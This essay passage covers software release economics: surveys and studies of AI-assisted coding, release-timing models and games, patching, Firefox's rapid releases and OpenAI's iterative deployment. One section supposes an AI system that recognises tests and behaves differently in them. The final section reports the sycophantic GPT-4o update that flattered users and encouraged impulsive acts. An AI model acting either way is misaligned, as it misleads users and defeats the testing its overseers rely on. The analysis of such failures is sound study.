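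AI coding tools offer a newer test because they let an existing team write code faster without necessarily changing how the team checks it. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). The report looked at throughput (how many changes a team delivers and how quickly) and instability, which reflects how often releases go wrong.

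The main estimate, quoted in RedMonk (2025), is that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report being more effective but also more instability. Greater AI use also went with higher throughput. This estimate tries to hold the organisation fixed, unlike DORA's older comparison of good and bad organisations, and it shows speed and reliability moving in opposite directions.

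A year earlier, DORA's survey had linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page. The page quotes the researcher Laura Tacho, who blamed larger batches rather than bad code. Only the throughput result reversed within a year. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

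The latest report, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), still relies on the 2025 survey. Of the effects of AI use it lists, instability was the second largest, after individual effectiveness. Yet people who used AI more also reported better code. Both could be true if each change is slightly better but there are too many changes for the existing tests and reviewers to handle. DORA recommends small batches, strong version control and automated tests. It expects the instability to be temporary, but the problem has now appeared in two consecutive surveys.

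The surveys share a weakness with the older studies of managers, because they rely on people's descriptions of their own work (DORA, *Survey Questions*). Such answers can change quickly. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse. Developers may have been too enthusiastic at first, or may have since begun to count the time they spend correcting the output.

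He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, examined the code itself instead of relying on self-reports. They matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | How long it lasted |
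|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Two months |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30.3% | Throughout the study |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | Throughout the study |

The added warnings and complexity outlasted the gain in speed. He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings or more complex code later added new code more slowly. This slowdown is a kind of rework, because developers have to deal with the results of earlier haste. But it was too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared. Complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain, so He and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

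Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. A project that had grown just as quickly without Cursor would have had about as many, so by this measure the tool seems to have moved these projects along their old frontier. Complexity, however, was about 9% higher than in projects of similar size and pace. Neither measure counts actual failures, and some warnings are false alarms. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so they probably had less testing and review than a company's software would. The AI models behind such tools have also improved a great deal since then.

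More recent data from companies suggest the same. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises the firm's 2026 report, which uses two years of records from 22,000 developers. Developers completed 33.7% more tasks, but incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) more than tripled. Faros sells software for managing AI-assisted development, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this problem, and these records can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes over those two years.

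Checking code has become a bottleneck in many software teams. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the software company JetBrains in which teams complained of pressure on reviewers and worried about reliability. As in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model of research races, it matters which stage of the work AI tools speed up. A tool that speeds up only writing code gives reviewers more to check in the same time.

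Some companies are now also trying to speed up checking. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month with AI. The company responded by changing how it tests and monitors its software and expanding its capacity to undo faulty releases. If a company doubles its changes, it must halve the share that fail to keep the number of failures the same.

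## When to stop testing software, alone and against a rival

A software team that can find faults faster still has to decide when to stop looking. Testers rarely find every fault in a large program, so in practice the firm chooses how many to ship. To estimate what more testing would find, engineers use a reliability-growth model, a statistical model of how the number of remaining faults falls during testing.

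### The release rule

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one of the simplest. A program starts with about a faults, and testing finds each of them at the same rate, b a week. After t weeks, the testers can expect to have found

a(1 − e^(−bt))

faults, which leaves ae^(−bt). If a is 100 and b is 0.05, they find about five faults in the first week. After 44 weeks, about 11 faults are left, and the testers find a new one only every two weeks or so.

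Okumoto and Goel (1980) turned this model into a rule for choosing the release date. Suppose a fault costs c1 to fix before launch and c2 to fix afterwards, and each week of testing costs c3. The total cost of releasing after t weeks is then

c1 × a(1 − e^(−bt)) + c2 × ae^(−bt) + c3 × t

Another week of testing finds about abe^(−bt) faults, and finding a fault before launch saves c2 − c1. The firm should stop when the weekly saving has fallen to the weekly cost of testing, which happens at

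T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

The table applies this to the same program, with c1 = 1. The last column assumes that use reveals faults at the same weekly rate as testing.

| Cost of a week's delay (c3) | Cost of a fault after launch (c2) | Weeks of testing | Faults shipped | Chance of no failure in the first week of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 44 | 11 | 58% |
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 44 | 11% |
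| 5 | 100 | 92 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 100 | 64 | 4 | 82% |

Competition enters through c3. Suppose there is a 3% chance each week that a rival launches first, and that this would cost the firm 500. Waiting a week then carries an expected loss of 15, which raises c3 from 5 to 20. The firm stops testing 28 weeks sooner and ships four times as many faults. It also stops 28 weeks sooner if a fault after launch costs 100, but in that case it still tests for more than a year. If field faults cost only 10 and delay costs 45 a week or more, the firm does best to release the program untested. (A firm that can repair its product cheaply after launch has a low c2, and may launch early for that reason.)

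The number of faults shipped is c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which doesn't depend on how many the program started with. A program with 200 faults needs 14 more weeks of testing than one with 100, but the firm ships both with 11. If better testing doubles b to 0.1, the firm tests the 100-fault program for 29 weeks instead of 44 and ships it with 5.6 faults instead of 11.

The firm's costs also change very little near the best release date. Releasing ten weeks early, after 34 weeks, raises its total cost by less than 4%, from 420 to 435, but customers get 18 faults instead of 11. Even a weak reason to hurry can therefore make the software much less reliable.

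A minimum standard prevents this. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) describes a version in which the firm minimises its costs but must reach a set level of reliability. If the program must have a 95% chance of getting through its first week without a failure, the firm has to test for 91 weeks, whether delay costs 5 a week or 20.

### Two firms with one buyer

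The release rule requires an estimate of how much a rival adds to the cost of delay. *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing* (Zeephongsekul and Chiera, 1995) instead models the rival as a second firm that chooses its own release date.

The two firms write programs that do the same job. A program released at time t has a chance A(t) of selling. This chance is zero at the start, when the program is too faulty, and zero again at the end of its life cycle, when it is obsolete. In between, it rises to a single peak. If firm 1 releases at time x and firm 2 at time y, firm 1 expects to earn

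p × A₁(x) − C₁(x) if it is first

p × (1 − A₂(y)) × A₁(x) − C₁(x) if it is second

where p is the price and C₁ is the cost of testing and repairs, as in the release rule. The second firm can sell its program only if the first has failed to.

Without a rival, a firm should release its program between the date when it is most likely to sell (week 30, for example) and the date that minimises the firm's costs (week 44, for example). A rival gives the firm a reason to release earlier than it would alone.

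How much earlier a firm stops testing depends partly on what it can see of its rival. Game theorists borrow two terms from duels. In a noisy game, each side knows at once when the other has acted, as if it had heard a shot, and in a silent game neither side knows. Zeephongsekul and Chiera described their game as noisy, but Ito, Dohi and colleagues pointed out in *The Software Release Games Revised* (1999) that it is silent, since neither firm can react to the other's release.

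In the equilibrium of a silent game, each firm usually picks its release date at random from a range, with probabilities that make every date in the range equally profitable for its rival. Fixed dates close together are usually not an equilibrium, because if one firm were sure to release in week 40, the other would release in week 39. A real manager wouldn't choose a date at random, but the rival may be just as uncertain about the date as if the manager had.

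### An example with silent and noisy releases

*Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) gives formulas for a simpler game of the same family. Two shooters, each with one bullet, walk towards their targets. Their aim improves as they get closer, but the contest may end at any moment, and only the first to hit a target wins.

Suppose two software firms are in this position over 100 weeks, and each can release once. A program released in week t has a t% chance of working. The market is equally likely to close in any week, and the first firm to release a working program before it closes wins. For simplicity, the example omits the costs of testing and repairs.

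A firm without a rival should release in week 50. The market then has a 50% chance of still being open and the program has a 50% chance of working, so the firm has a 25% chance of success.

If two firms can't see each other, the formulas give planned release dates from week 23 to week 50. Earlier dates are more likely, and half of the planned releases come before week 28. Each firm succeeds about 18% of the time.

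If the firms can see each other, one that has watched its rival fail can safely wait until week 50 to release. Before week 25, a firm would rather go second and hope its rival fails, but after week 25 it would rather go first. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, preemption therefore brings the first release forward to about week 25. Each firm succeeds about 19% of the time.

Whether the firms can see each other hardly affects the timing of the first release, which comes in week 26 on average when they can't. It matters more for the second firm, which can finish its testing if it sees its rival fail, because that failure ends the race.

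With visible releases, the two firms together produce a working program 37.5% of the time, versus 25% for a single firm. But the chance that somebody releases a program that doesn't work rises from 25% to 56%. Whether the race is good for the public therefore depends on how much harm a failed release does.

The result for visible releases also depends on what each firm earns if both release at the same moment. If each could still collect the full reward for a working program, both waiting until week 50 would also be an equilibrium. Full rewards for both would be an odd assumption with a single buyer.

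### How far to trust the games

The mathematics of these games has needed several corrections. Ito and colleagues found that Zeephongsekul and Chiera's method of calculating the equilibrium didn't always give a unique answer, and for some values didn't work at all. Dohi, Osaki and Teraoka (2000) published a replacement method that was easier to calculate, along with solutions for noisy games. Saito and Dohi (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games*, found faults in both methods and showed that equilibria exist in silent and noisy release games under certain conditions on the parameters.

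The economic assumptions are at least as doubtful. Ruggeri and Soyer note that the payoffs suit a market with one customer who buys once, and that in the model each firm knows the other's chance of selling at every date. With many customers, a latecomer could still sell something, perhaps at a lower price, and would have less reason to hurry. The formula also charges a firm for repairs after launch even if nobody has bought its program, which probably makes the firms in the model more careful than real ones.

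Ruggeri and Soyer also describe a game inside a single firm, from Feijs (2001). A programmer and a tester each choose between good and sloppy work. If both are sloppy, each gets a payoff of 2, because they save effort. If both do good work, each gets only 1. If just one does good work, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each is therefore better off doing good work whatever the other does, so rivalry between them produces careful work. This no longer holds if the two agree to go easy on each other, much as the managers did in Ford and Sterman's liars' club.

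### Estimating the faults that are left

To apply the release rule, a firm has to estimate a and b from the faults it has found so far. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella tested how well this works on a published record of 397 faults. They assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 afterwards, and that testing cost $20 per unit of time.

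The complete record shows that the cheapest release date would have been 79,397 time units after the start. The model, fitted to the same record, gave 60,069, which would have cost 4% more than the minimum. But managers have to decide before the record is complete. When Nagaraju and Fiondella refitted the model every 500 units, using only the faults found by then, the rule first indicated release at 30,500. Releasing then would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Their figures imply that customers would have received about 90 more faults than at the best date.

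A firm that keeps checking and stops at the first favourable estimate will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too optimistic, which may be part of the problem. Waiting for another 20 estimates reduced the extra cost to about 5%, and releasing at 51,000 would have nearly eliminated it. These results come from only one program, and Nagaraju and Fiondella had to assume that it contained no faults beyond the 397. If it contained more, releasing early would have cost even more. A firm with a rival close behind also has a reason to act on the first favourable estimate.

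*A Sequential Software Release Policy* (Chang, 2004) gives a release rule that accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate. After each failure, the firm fixes the fault, updates its estimate of the failure rate and calculates how much longer to test. If no failure occurs in that time, it releases the program. In one example based on real failure data, the firm released the program after the sixth failure. When testing cost a tenth as much, it released the program after the 52nd. The decision can thus depend heavily on the cost of testing time, and a rival changes that cost.

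### Repairs, severity and use

The basic model also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults. *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time* (Kapur, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) examines what happens when repairs fail or create new faults. Suppose one repair in five introduces a new fault that is as easy to find as the others. In the first example, with 100 faults and a delay cost of 5, the firm should then test for 55 weeks instead of 44. If it still stops at 44 weeks, it ships the software with 17 faults instead of 11.

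If testing finds serious and trivial faults at the same rate, the firm can count them alike and use their average cost as c2. For example, if one of the 100 faults would cost 10,000 after launch and the others 10 each, the average is about 110, and the firm should test for 94 weeks. But the firm has to know that such a fault may exist, and c2 includes only the damage that the firm itself pays for. *Determination of Optimal Software Release Time Based on Number of Errors* (Yoo, Lee and Park, 2011) separates major errors from minor ones and has the firm test until it has found and corrected a set number of major errors.

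A larger problem is that customers may not use the program the way the testers did. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faults are in functions that the tests never reach. The testers' results will then look like those of a program with 80 faults. The rule gives a release date of week 39, when the firm expects to ship 11 faults but ships 31. Ruggeri and Soyer mention the remedy of listing the operations that users perform and calculating a separate testing time for each. This helps only if the firm can foresee how people will use the product.

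### Rare faults and faults that tests can't reveal

For rare, severe faults, the release rule can give absurdly long testing times. Suppose a fault would cost 1,000,000 after launch, but each week of testing costs 5 and has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The rule then gives about 5,300 weeks, or a century. If the firm instead follows the ordinary fault curve and stops after 44 weeks, it has a 4% chance of having found the fault. Even after 92 weeks, the chance is only 9%. The curve will have flattened by then because the testers have found nearly all the common faults, so a flat curve is almost no evidence that they have found the rare one.

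A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. After 92 weeks without a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3% a week, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 weeks, the firm would need about 30,000 weeks of failure-free testing. Running a thousand copies for 30 weeks would be enough, but only if the tests include the unusual conditions that trigger the failure. Malaiya (1994) concluded that engineers can predict very high reliability only if they force their tests to cover the critical components, instead of waiting for ordinary use to reach them.

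Some faults never appear in tests, however long the testing lasts. A program might contain code that recognises test equipment, or an AI system might have learned to tell a test from ordinary use. The table compares three possible faults. For each, the firm initially believes there is a 10% chance that the fault is present, then sees no sign of it.

| Rate at which testing reveals the fault | Chance it is present after 44 weeks | Chance it is present after 92 weeks |
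|---|---|---|
| 5% a week | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% a week | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, the firm learns nothing from the tests, so an extra week of testing only costs money. Repairs can even make the evidence misleading. If developers keep changing a system until it passes, they may remove the bad behaviour only under test conditions. The testers then find fewer and fewer faults, just as they would if the system were improving.

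Ruggeri and Soyer describe a model by Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013) in which testers choose their tests partly at random, so that programmers can't predict which ones to prepare for. Random selection doesn't help if the system can recognise something that all the tests have in common. The firm would then have to make its tests indistinguishable from real use, examine how the system works inside, or watch it after release, when the first sign of the fault may be an accident.

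## Releasing early and repairing later

Most software firms expect to fix some faults after launch. The release rule gives each such repair a fixed cost, c2. But a firm can choose how much to invest in repairs, and that choice affects how early it should release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the two decisions together.

Once engineers have written a software patch, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing. When General Electric's compressors failed, by contrast, the company had to pay for each refrigerator separately.

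### Why a larger market favours early release

A small example shows the reasoning. Take the program from the release rule, with 100 faults that testing finds at 5% a week, and suppose it becomes obsolete after 200 weeks. The firm first chooses its release date, t, and its investment in patching, m. It then sets a price, and customers, who know how many faults are left and how well the firm will patch them, decide whether to buy. If B faults remain at release, the product's quality is

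Q = (200 − t) − 2B/(1 + m)

measured in weeks of trouble-free use. An unpatched fault spoils the equivalent of two weeks, and patching reduces the loss by removing faults sooner. The keenest customer would pay Q for the product, the least keen would pay nothing, and the other customers are spread evenly between them. A monopolist does best to charge Q/2. Half of the N potential customers then buy, so

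Profit = NQ/4 − 1,250m²

The last term is the cost of patching, which doesn't depend on N.

Another week of testing removes 5% of the remaining faults, but customers lose a week of use. The firm should therefore stop testing when 5% of 2B/(1 + m) has fallen to 1, which leaves 10(1 + m) faults in the product. It ships after 46 weeks with 10 faults if it can't patch at all (m = 0), and after 32 weeks with 20 faults if m is 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) call patching and early entry complements because a firm that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier.

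The investment is more worthwhile when more customers benefit from it.

| Potential customers | Monopolist's patching (m) | Monopolist's release | Faults shipped | Best release for society | Faults shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Week 32 | 20 | Week 27 | 26 |
| 3,000 | 2 | Week 24 | 30 | Week 18 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 4 | Week 14 | 50 | Week 8 | 68 |

In this example, better patching doesn't reduce the trouble faults cause customers, because the firm uses all of the improvement to release sooner. However much the firm invests, the keenest customer loses the equivalent of 20 weeks of use to faults.

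The repair bill for a physical product grows in proportion to the number of copies, and so does the benefit. Market size therefore cancels out, and Arora and colleagues found that it does not affect the quality of physical goods. In their model, a software monopolist with comparable costs releases a product with more bugs than a maker of physical goods would, but invests more in support afterwards.

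The example leaves out the testers' wages. Like the cost of patching, these don't depend on the number of copies, so a larger market makes both easier to pay for. If testing costs 250 a week, the monopolist ships 51, 45 and 57 faults in the three markets, with no clear trend. The argument for early release in large markets is therefore strongest when the main drawback of testing is delay.

### Why a monopolist releases too late

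Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases later than is best for society, and with fewer bugs. The number of copies again explains this. A monopolist charges a price that many potential customers refuse to pay, although serving them would cost almost nothing. Because it has fewer copies to repair, it invests less in patching and has to test for longer. In the example, half of the potential customers don't buy, and another unit of quality earns the monopolist N/4 but is worth N/2 to society.

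This result counts only the harm to customers. If each fault harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the customer using the program, the best release date in the middle row would be week 32, with 20 faults. The monopolist would still release in week 24, with 30 faults, but that would now be too early instead of too late.

### The better product with more bugs

The 2003 version adds a second firm. Arora and colleagues found that the firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product initially has more bugs than its rival's, but customers still prefer it because they can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching.

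Suppose that, in the market with 3,000 potential customers, a rival sells a product worth half as much to each of them as the better firm's. Competition forces the better firm to cut its price from 50% of Q to 29%, and it sells to 57% of potential customers instead of half. Improving its product further also widens its lead, which eases the pressure on its price. Another unit of quality therefore earns it 0.28N instead of 0.25N, so it patches more and releases in week 23 with 31 faults. If the rival's product is worth 80% as much, the better firm releases in week 21 with 34 faults.

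The weaker firm has the opposite incentive. Improving its product brings it closer to the leader, which makes the two firms compete harder on price. It therefore invests little in patching and has to test for longer before release.

Competition thus makes the better firm release earlier and with more faults, though not because it fears its rival will launch first. Anyone who judged the products by their bugs at launch would also pick the wrong one as better. But the result depends on buyers being able to judge in advance how well a firm will patch its product. If they can't, a firm could release early, promise patches and then not spend the money on them.

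### Customers as testers

Customers can also find the faults. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) mentions that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day. According to a 2002 memo from Microsoft's chief executive, error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with a single update.

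In August and Niculescu's model, the firm's testers find faults before the release, and customers find them afterward. The rate at which customers find a given fault is the number of users, times the share who send reports, times the rate at which a single user runs into it. If each user has a 0.001% chance a week of running into a given fault, and a quarter of users send reports, then 20,000 users find faults as fast as testers who have a 5% chance a week of finding each one. With 200,000 users, the rate is ten times as high.

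The firm's profit is its price times the number of users it has gained by the end of the product's life, minus the costs of testing, reading reports, fixing faults and losing goodwill. The goodwill cost at any moment is proportional to the number of users times the number of faults per unit of code, so a fault found while there are few users does less damage. Faults also slow the arrival of new users.

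August and Niculescu found that when more customers report errors, a firm should release earlier if lost goodwill is expensive compared with handling reports, because the reports get faults fixed sooner. If handling reports is the larger expense and customers add little to what the testers find, the firm should release later and find more of the faults itself. In one simulation of this kind, more reporting delayed the best release date, but in a market twice as large it brought the date forward. The shifts were small, at most about 5% of the time to release.

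The best time to release also depends on the maturity of the firm's development process. August and Niculescu cite 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code for firms at the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model and 1.05 for those at the highest. A mature firm should generally release as soon as it has a complete version, while a less mature one with a long-lived product should keep testing. But if faults strongly deter buyers, an immature firm may have to test for so long before anyone will adopt the product that little of the product's life is left. In that case, it should release as soon as buyers are willing to adopt.

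The firm can also use its price to control how many testers it has. When more customers report errors, a mature firm with high goodwill costs should charge less, because each extra user replaces some of its own testing. A less mature firm with low goodwill costs may do better to raise its price slightly, to keep some customers away until the product has improved. August and Niculescu cite Microsoft's Office Professional as suggestive evidence for the first case. Its price fell from $599 for the 2000 version to $499 for the 2003 version while error reporting improved. This is weak support, since prices fall for many reasons.

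August and Niculescu treat all faults as equally severe, though in a preliminary simulation the firm released later when more faults were severe. They also assume that the firm stops testing at release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* drops this second assumption for custom-built business software. A firm that keeps testing after release doesn't have to rely on its customers to find all the remaining faults. The best time to release is then earlier, but the software is more reliable throughout its life and the expected cost is lower.

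### Competition and the speed of repairs

The firm in August and Niculescu's model has no rivals, and the evidence on whether rivals speed up repairs is mixed. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws shared by several vendors and measured quality by the time to a patch. They found that both direct rivals and vendors in other markets with the same flaw affected patching times. A study of web browsers by Jo, summarised in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), instead found that vendors of free software respond better to security flaws when the market is more concentrated.

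Vendors may also be slow to release patches regardless of competition. In the model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor typically releases a patch later than is best for society. A public body that knows about the flaw can threaten to disclose it after a fixed period, and in this model the body should shorten that period to get the patch released sooner.

### What repair requires

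Releasing early and repairing later works only if the fault becomes apparent, the harm done before the repair is limited, and the fix reaches every copy.

A crash is easy to notice, and the program can report it automatically. A security flaw may cause no visible problem. August and Niculescu note that attackers can exploit one repeatedly before anybody detects it. Customers may also miss wrong output that looks plausible, such as a slightly incorrect drug dose. Having more users doesn't help much in finding such faults, because none of them knows there is anything to report.

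Even when a fault becomes apparent, customers usually discover it by being harmed, which is acceptable if they lose an afternoon's work but not if someone dies.

The harm from a security flaw depends on whether attackers find it before the vendor patches it. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw each week and the vendor takes ten weeks to patch it, there is an 18% chance that they will find it before the patch. If the vendor takes three weeks, the chance is 6%. The patch won't recover data that attackers have already copied.

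When a fault is repaired after release, the harm it has already done to customers often outweighs the engineers' work in fixing it. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found no evidence in 171 software projects that issues take more effort to resolve in later phases. That weakens one common argument for finding faults early, but effort doesn't include the harm to customers.

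Some copies never receive the fix. Suppose a fault surfaces after four weeks and the firm needs two more to write a patch. Users install the patch on 95% of copies after another two weeks on average, but the other 5% are never patched and stay in use for 200 weeks. If the fault does the same harm each week on every unpatched copy, that 5% accounts for more than half of the harm, and most of the harm from those copies comes after the firm considers the problem solved.

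Automatic updates help, but machines can remain vulnerable even after a vendor adopts them, according to *The Attack of the Clones*, which followed updates to ten applications on real computers. An attacker may need only one outdated program that opens a certain type of file. Some vendors also withhold patches from illegal copies. According to *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, this makes the flaw easier to exploit and is likely to change how hard hackers try.

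A firm that expected some copies to go unpatched would release later if customers paid less because of it. In the example with 3,000 potential customers, if a quarter of the copies never receive patches, this lower price leads the monopolist to test for 35 weeks instead of 24 and ship 18 faults instead of 30. If the harm falls on outsiders, for instance because attackers use the unpatched machines against other people, the price doesn't fall and the firm has no reason to wait.

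A vendor that runs the software on its own computers can update every customer at once. In the model in *Patching the Cloud*, such a vendor releases earlier and with more defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, and it patches a smaller share of those defects, even though it bears more of their cost. Being able to repair every copy therefore doesn't ensure that a firm will make the repairs.

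AI developers who offer a model only through their own servers are in a similar position to these vendors. They can replace the model or add a filter for all users at once, although they can't take back answers it has already given.

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, loses this control. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version, and the developer cannot update or delete it. Users who want a more accurate model will probably switch to a corrected one. But if the fault is that the model helps people write malware, those who use it for that will keep the old copy.

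## Iterative release and long testing before launch

A vendor that can update every copy of its software can release small changes every few weeks and learn from its users. It can also test a large new version for months before releasing it.

Frequent releases, like other small batches, make a new fault easier to trace. They also put each change in front of users sooner, and users do things that no tester thought of. Developers have less reason to force an unfinished feature into a release. When Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox browser about once a year, a feature that missed the date could wait another year. On a six-week schedule, it waits six weeks. After its first release on the new schedule, Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases improve quality.

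Long testing can find faults before anyone outside the firm encounters them, which matters most when the harm can't be undone. But testers find only the faults their tests can reveal, and users must wait longer for improvements, including fixes to the old version.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Mozilla switched Firefox to a six-week release schedule in 2011, partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already released rapidly. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared versions from before and after the switch, counting only bugs linked to crashes.

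| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| New bugs per day after release | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half in almost every version | Under half in every version |

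The first two rows don't prove that the schedules were equally reliable. Under the old schedule, crashes ranged from barely 10,000 to 200,000 a day depending on the version, so a moderate change would have been hard to detect. The totals also depend on how many people used each version.

The running times cover only sessions that ended in a crash, so they show that the browser crashed sooner when it did crash, not that it crashed more often. A Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the drop came around the time of Firefox 4, the last major version on the old schedule, and probably had other causes.

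The faster repairs may partly reflect which bugs Mozilla fixed. The median fixing time includes only fixed bugs, so a team that puts off its hardest bugs will have a lower median even if it works no faster. One of the two people who commented, possibly the same engineer, said that harder bugs now moved to later releases. But an earlier paper on the same switch, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, found that Mozilla also fixed high-priority bugs faster.

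A bug fix helps users only once they install a version that includes it. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) compares 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid releases. Developers fixed issues faster after the switch but took longer to include the fixes in a release. Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, likewise concluded that rapid releases may not bring fixes to users sooner.

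Users installed new versions faster. Firefox 4 took nine weeks to account for half of all crash reports, while Firefox 7 took four. But almost 20% of users stayed on an old version for a very long time. Many of them were companies that had no time to check that each new version worked with their other systems, and Mozilla later offered them a slower release schedule.

The switch also changed how Mozilla tested. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, analysed 312,502 test runs from 2006 to 2012, most of them manual. The median number of runs per day rose from 51 to 127, but fewer people did the testing, and they concentrated on a smaller set of tests and fewer platforms. Testing this way catches more of the faults the team expects but fewer of the others.

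Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks but tested each one for at least 18 weeks in three channels, so several versions were in testing at once. The Firefox evidence shows that a firm under competitive pressure can release far more often without a clear rise in crashes, but it doesn't show what happens if the firm tests each version less. Urgent fixes get less testing because they can't wait for the full schedule, and *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) warns that they could introduce new faults.

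Firefox is also only one program. Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed the wider literature. They found that firms use rapid releases even for some highly critical software, but they found little empirical evidence for the claimed benefits or drawbacks.

### Larger groups at each stage

Firefox's test channels reached about 100,000 people, then 1 million, then 10 million, before a version went to more than 100 million. The table shows how well such a sequence reveals common and rare faults, assuming each stage lasts six weeks and everyone who encounters a fault reports it.

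| Chance that a user runs into the fault in a week | Chance that the first group reveals it | Chance that any of the three groups reveals it | Users affected in the first six weeks after full release, if nobody has fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 45% | Almost 100% | 600 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.6% | 49% | 6 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.006% | 0.7% | 0.06 |

Releasing in stages works very well for the first fault, which Mozilla would probably find after a handful of people had run into it, instead of hundreds. Stages do almost nothing about the last fault, which would appear about once every two years after full release. That doesn't matter if the fault only closes the browser, but if it could cause a disaster, getting through all three stages without problems is no reassurance.

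The calculation also assumes that early users resemble later ones. The users of Firefox's first channel are mainly developers and contributors, who probably use a browser in unusual ways and notice more of its faults.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. It therefore treated existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and at first withheld its text model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also believes that gradual releases give society time to adapt, and so concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

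The argument for iterative release depends on how much one system's failures resemble the next one's. An early release can serve as a warning if a dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form, but users of an older model cannot discover an ability that only the newer model has. Learning from a release also takes time, and competition from a rival may push a developer to release the next model before anyone has understood the last one.

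Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in this post. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage also argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule would be risky for faults that tests can't reveal, because evidence of them would appear only after they had caused harm. If the risks became unacceptable, however, OpenAI might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools developed by the AI instead of the AI itself, according to the post.

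### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

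The update had generally done well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. It had also passed safety checks, but these dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

More of the same testing would probably not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so a larger trial measuring whether they liked the answers would have favoured the faulty model even more clearly. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the trial partly repeated the mistake that had caused the problem. A specific test for sycophancy might have caught it before launch, and the company has since added one.

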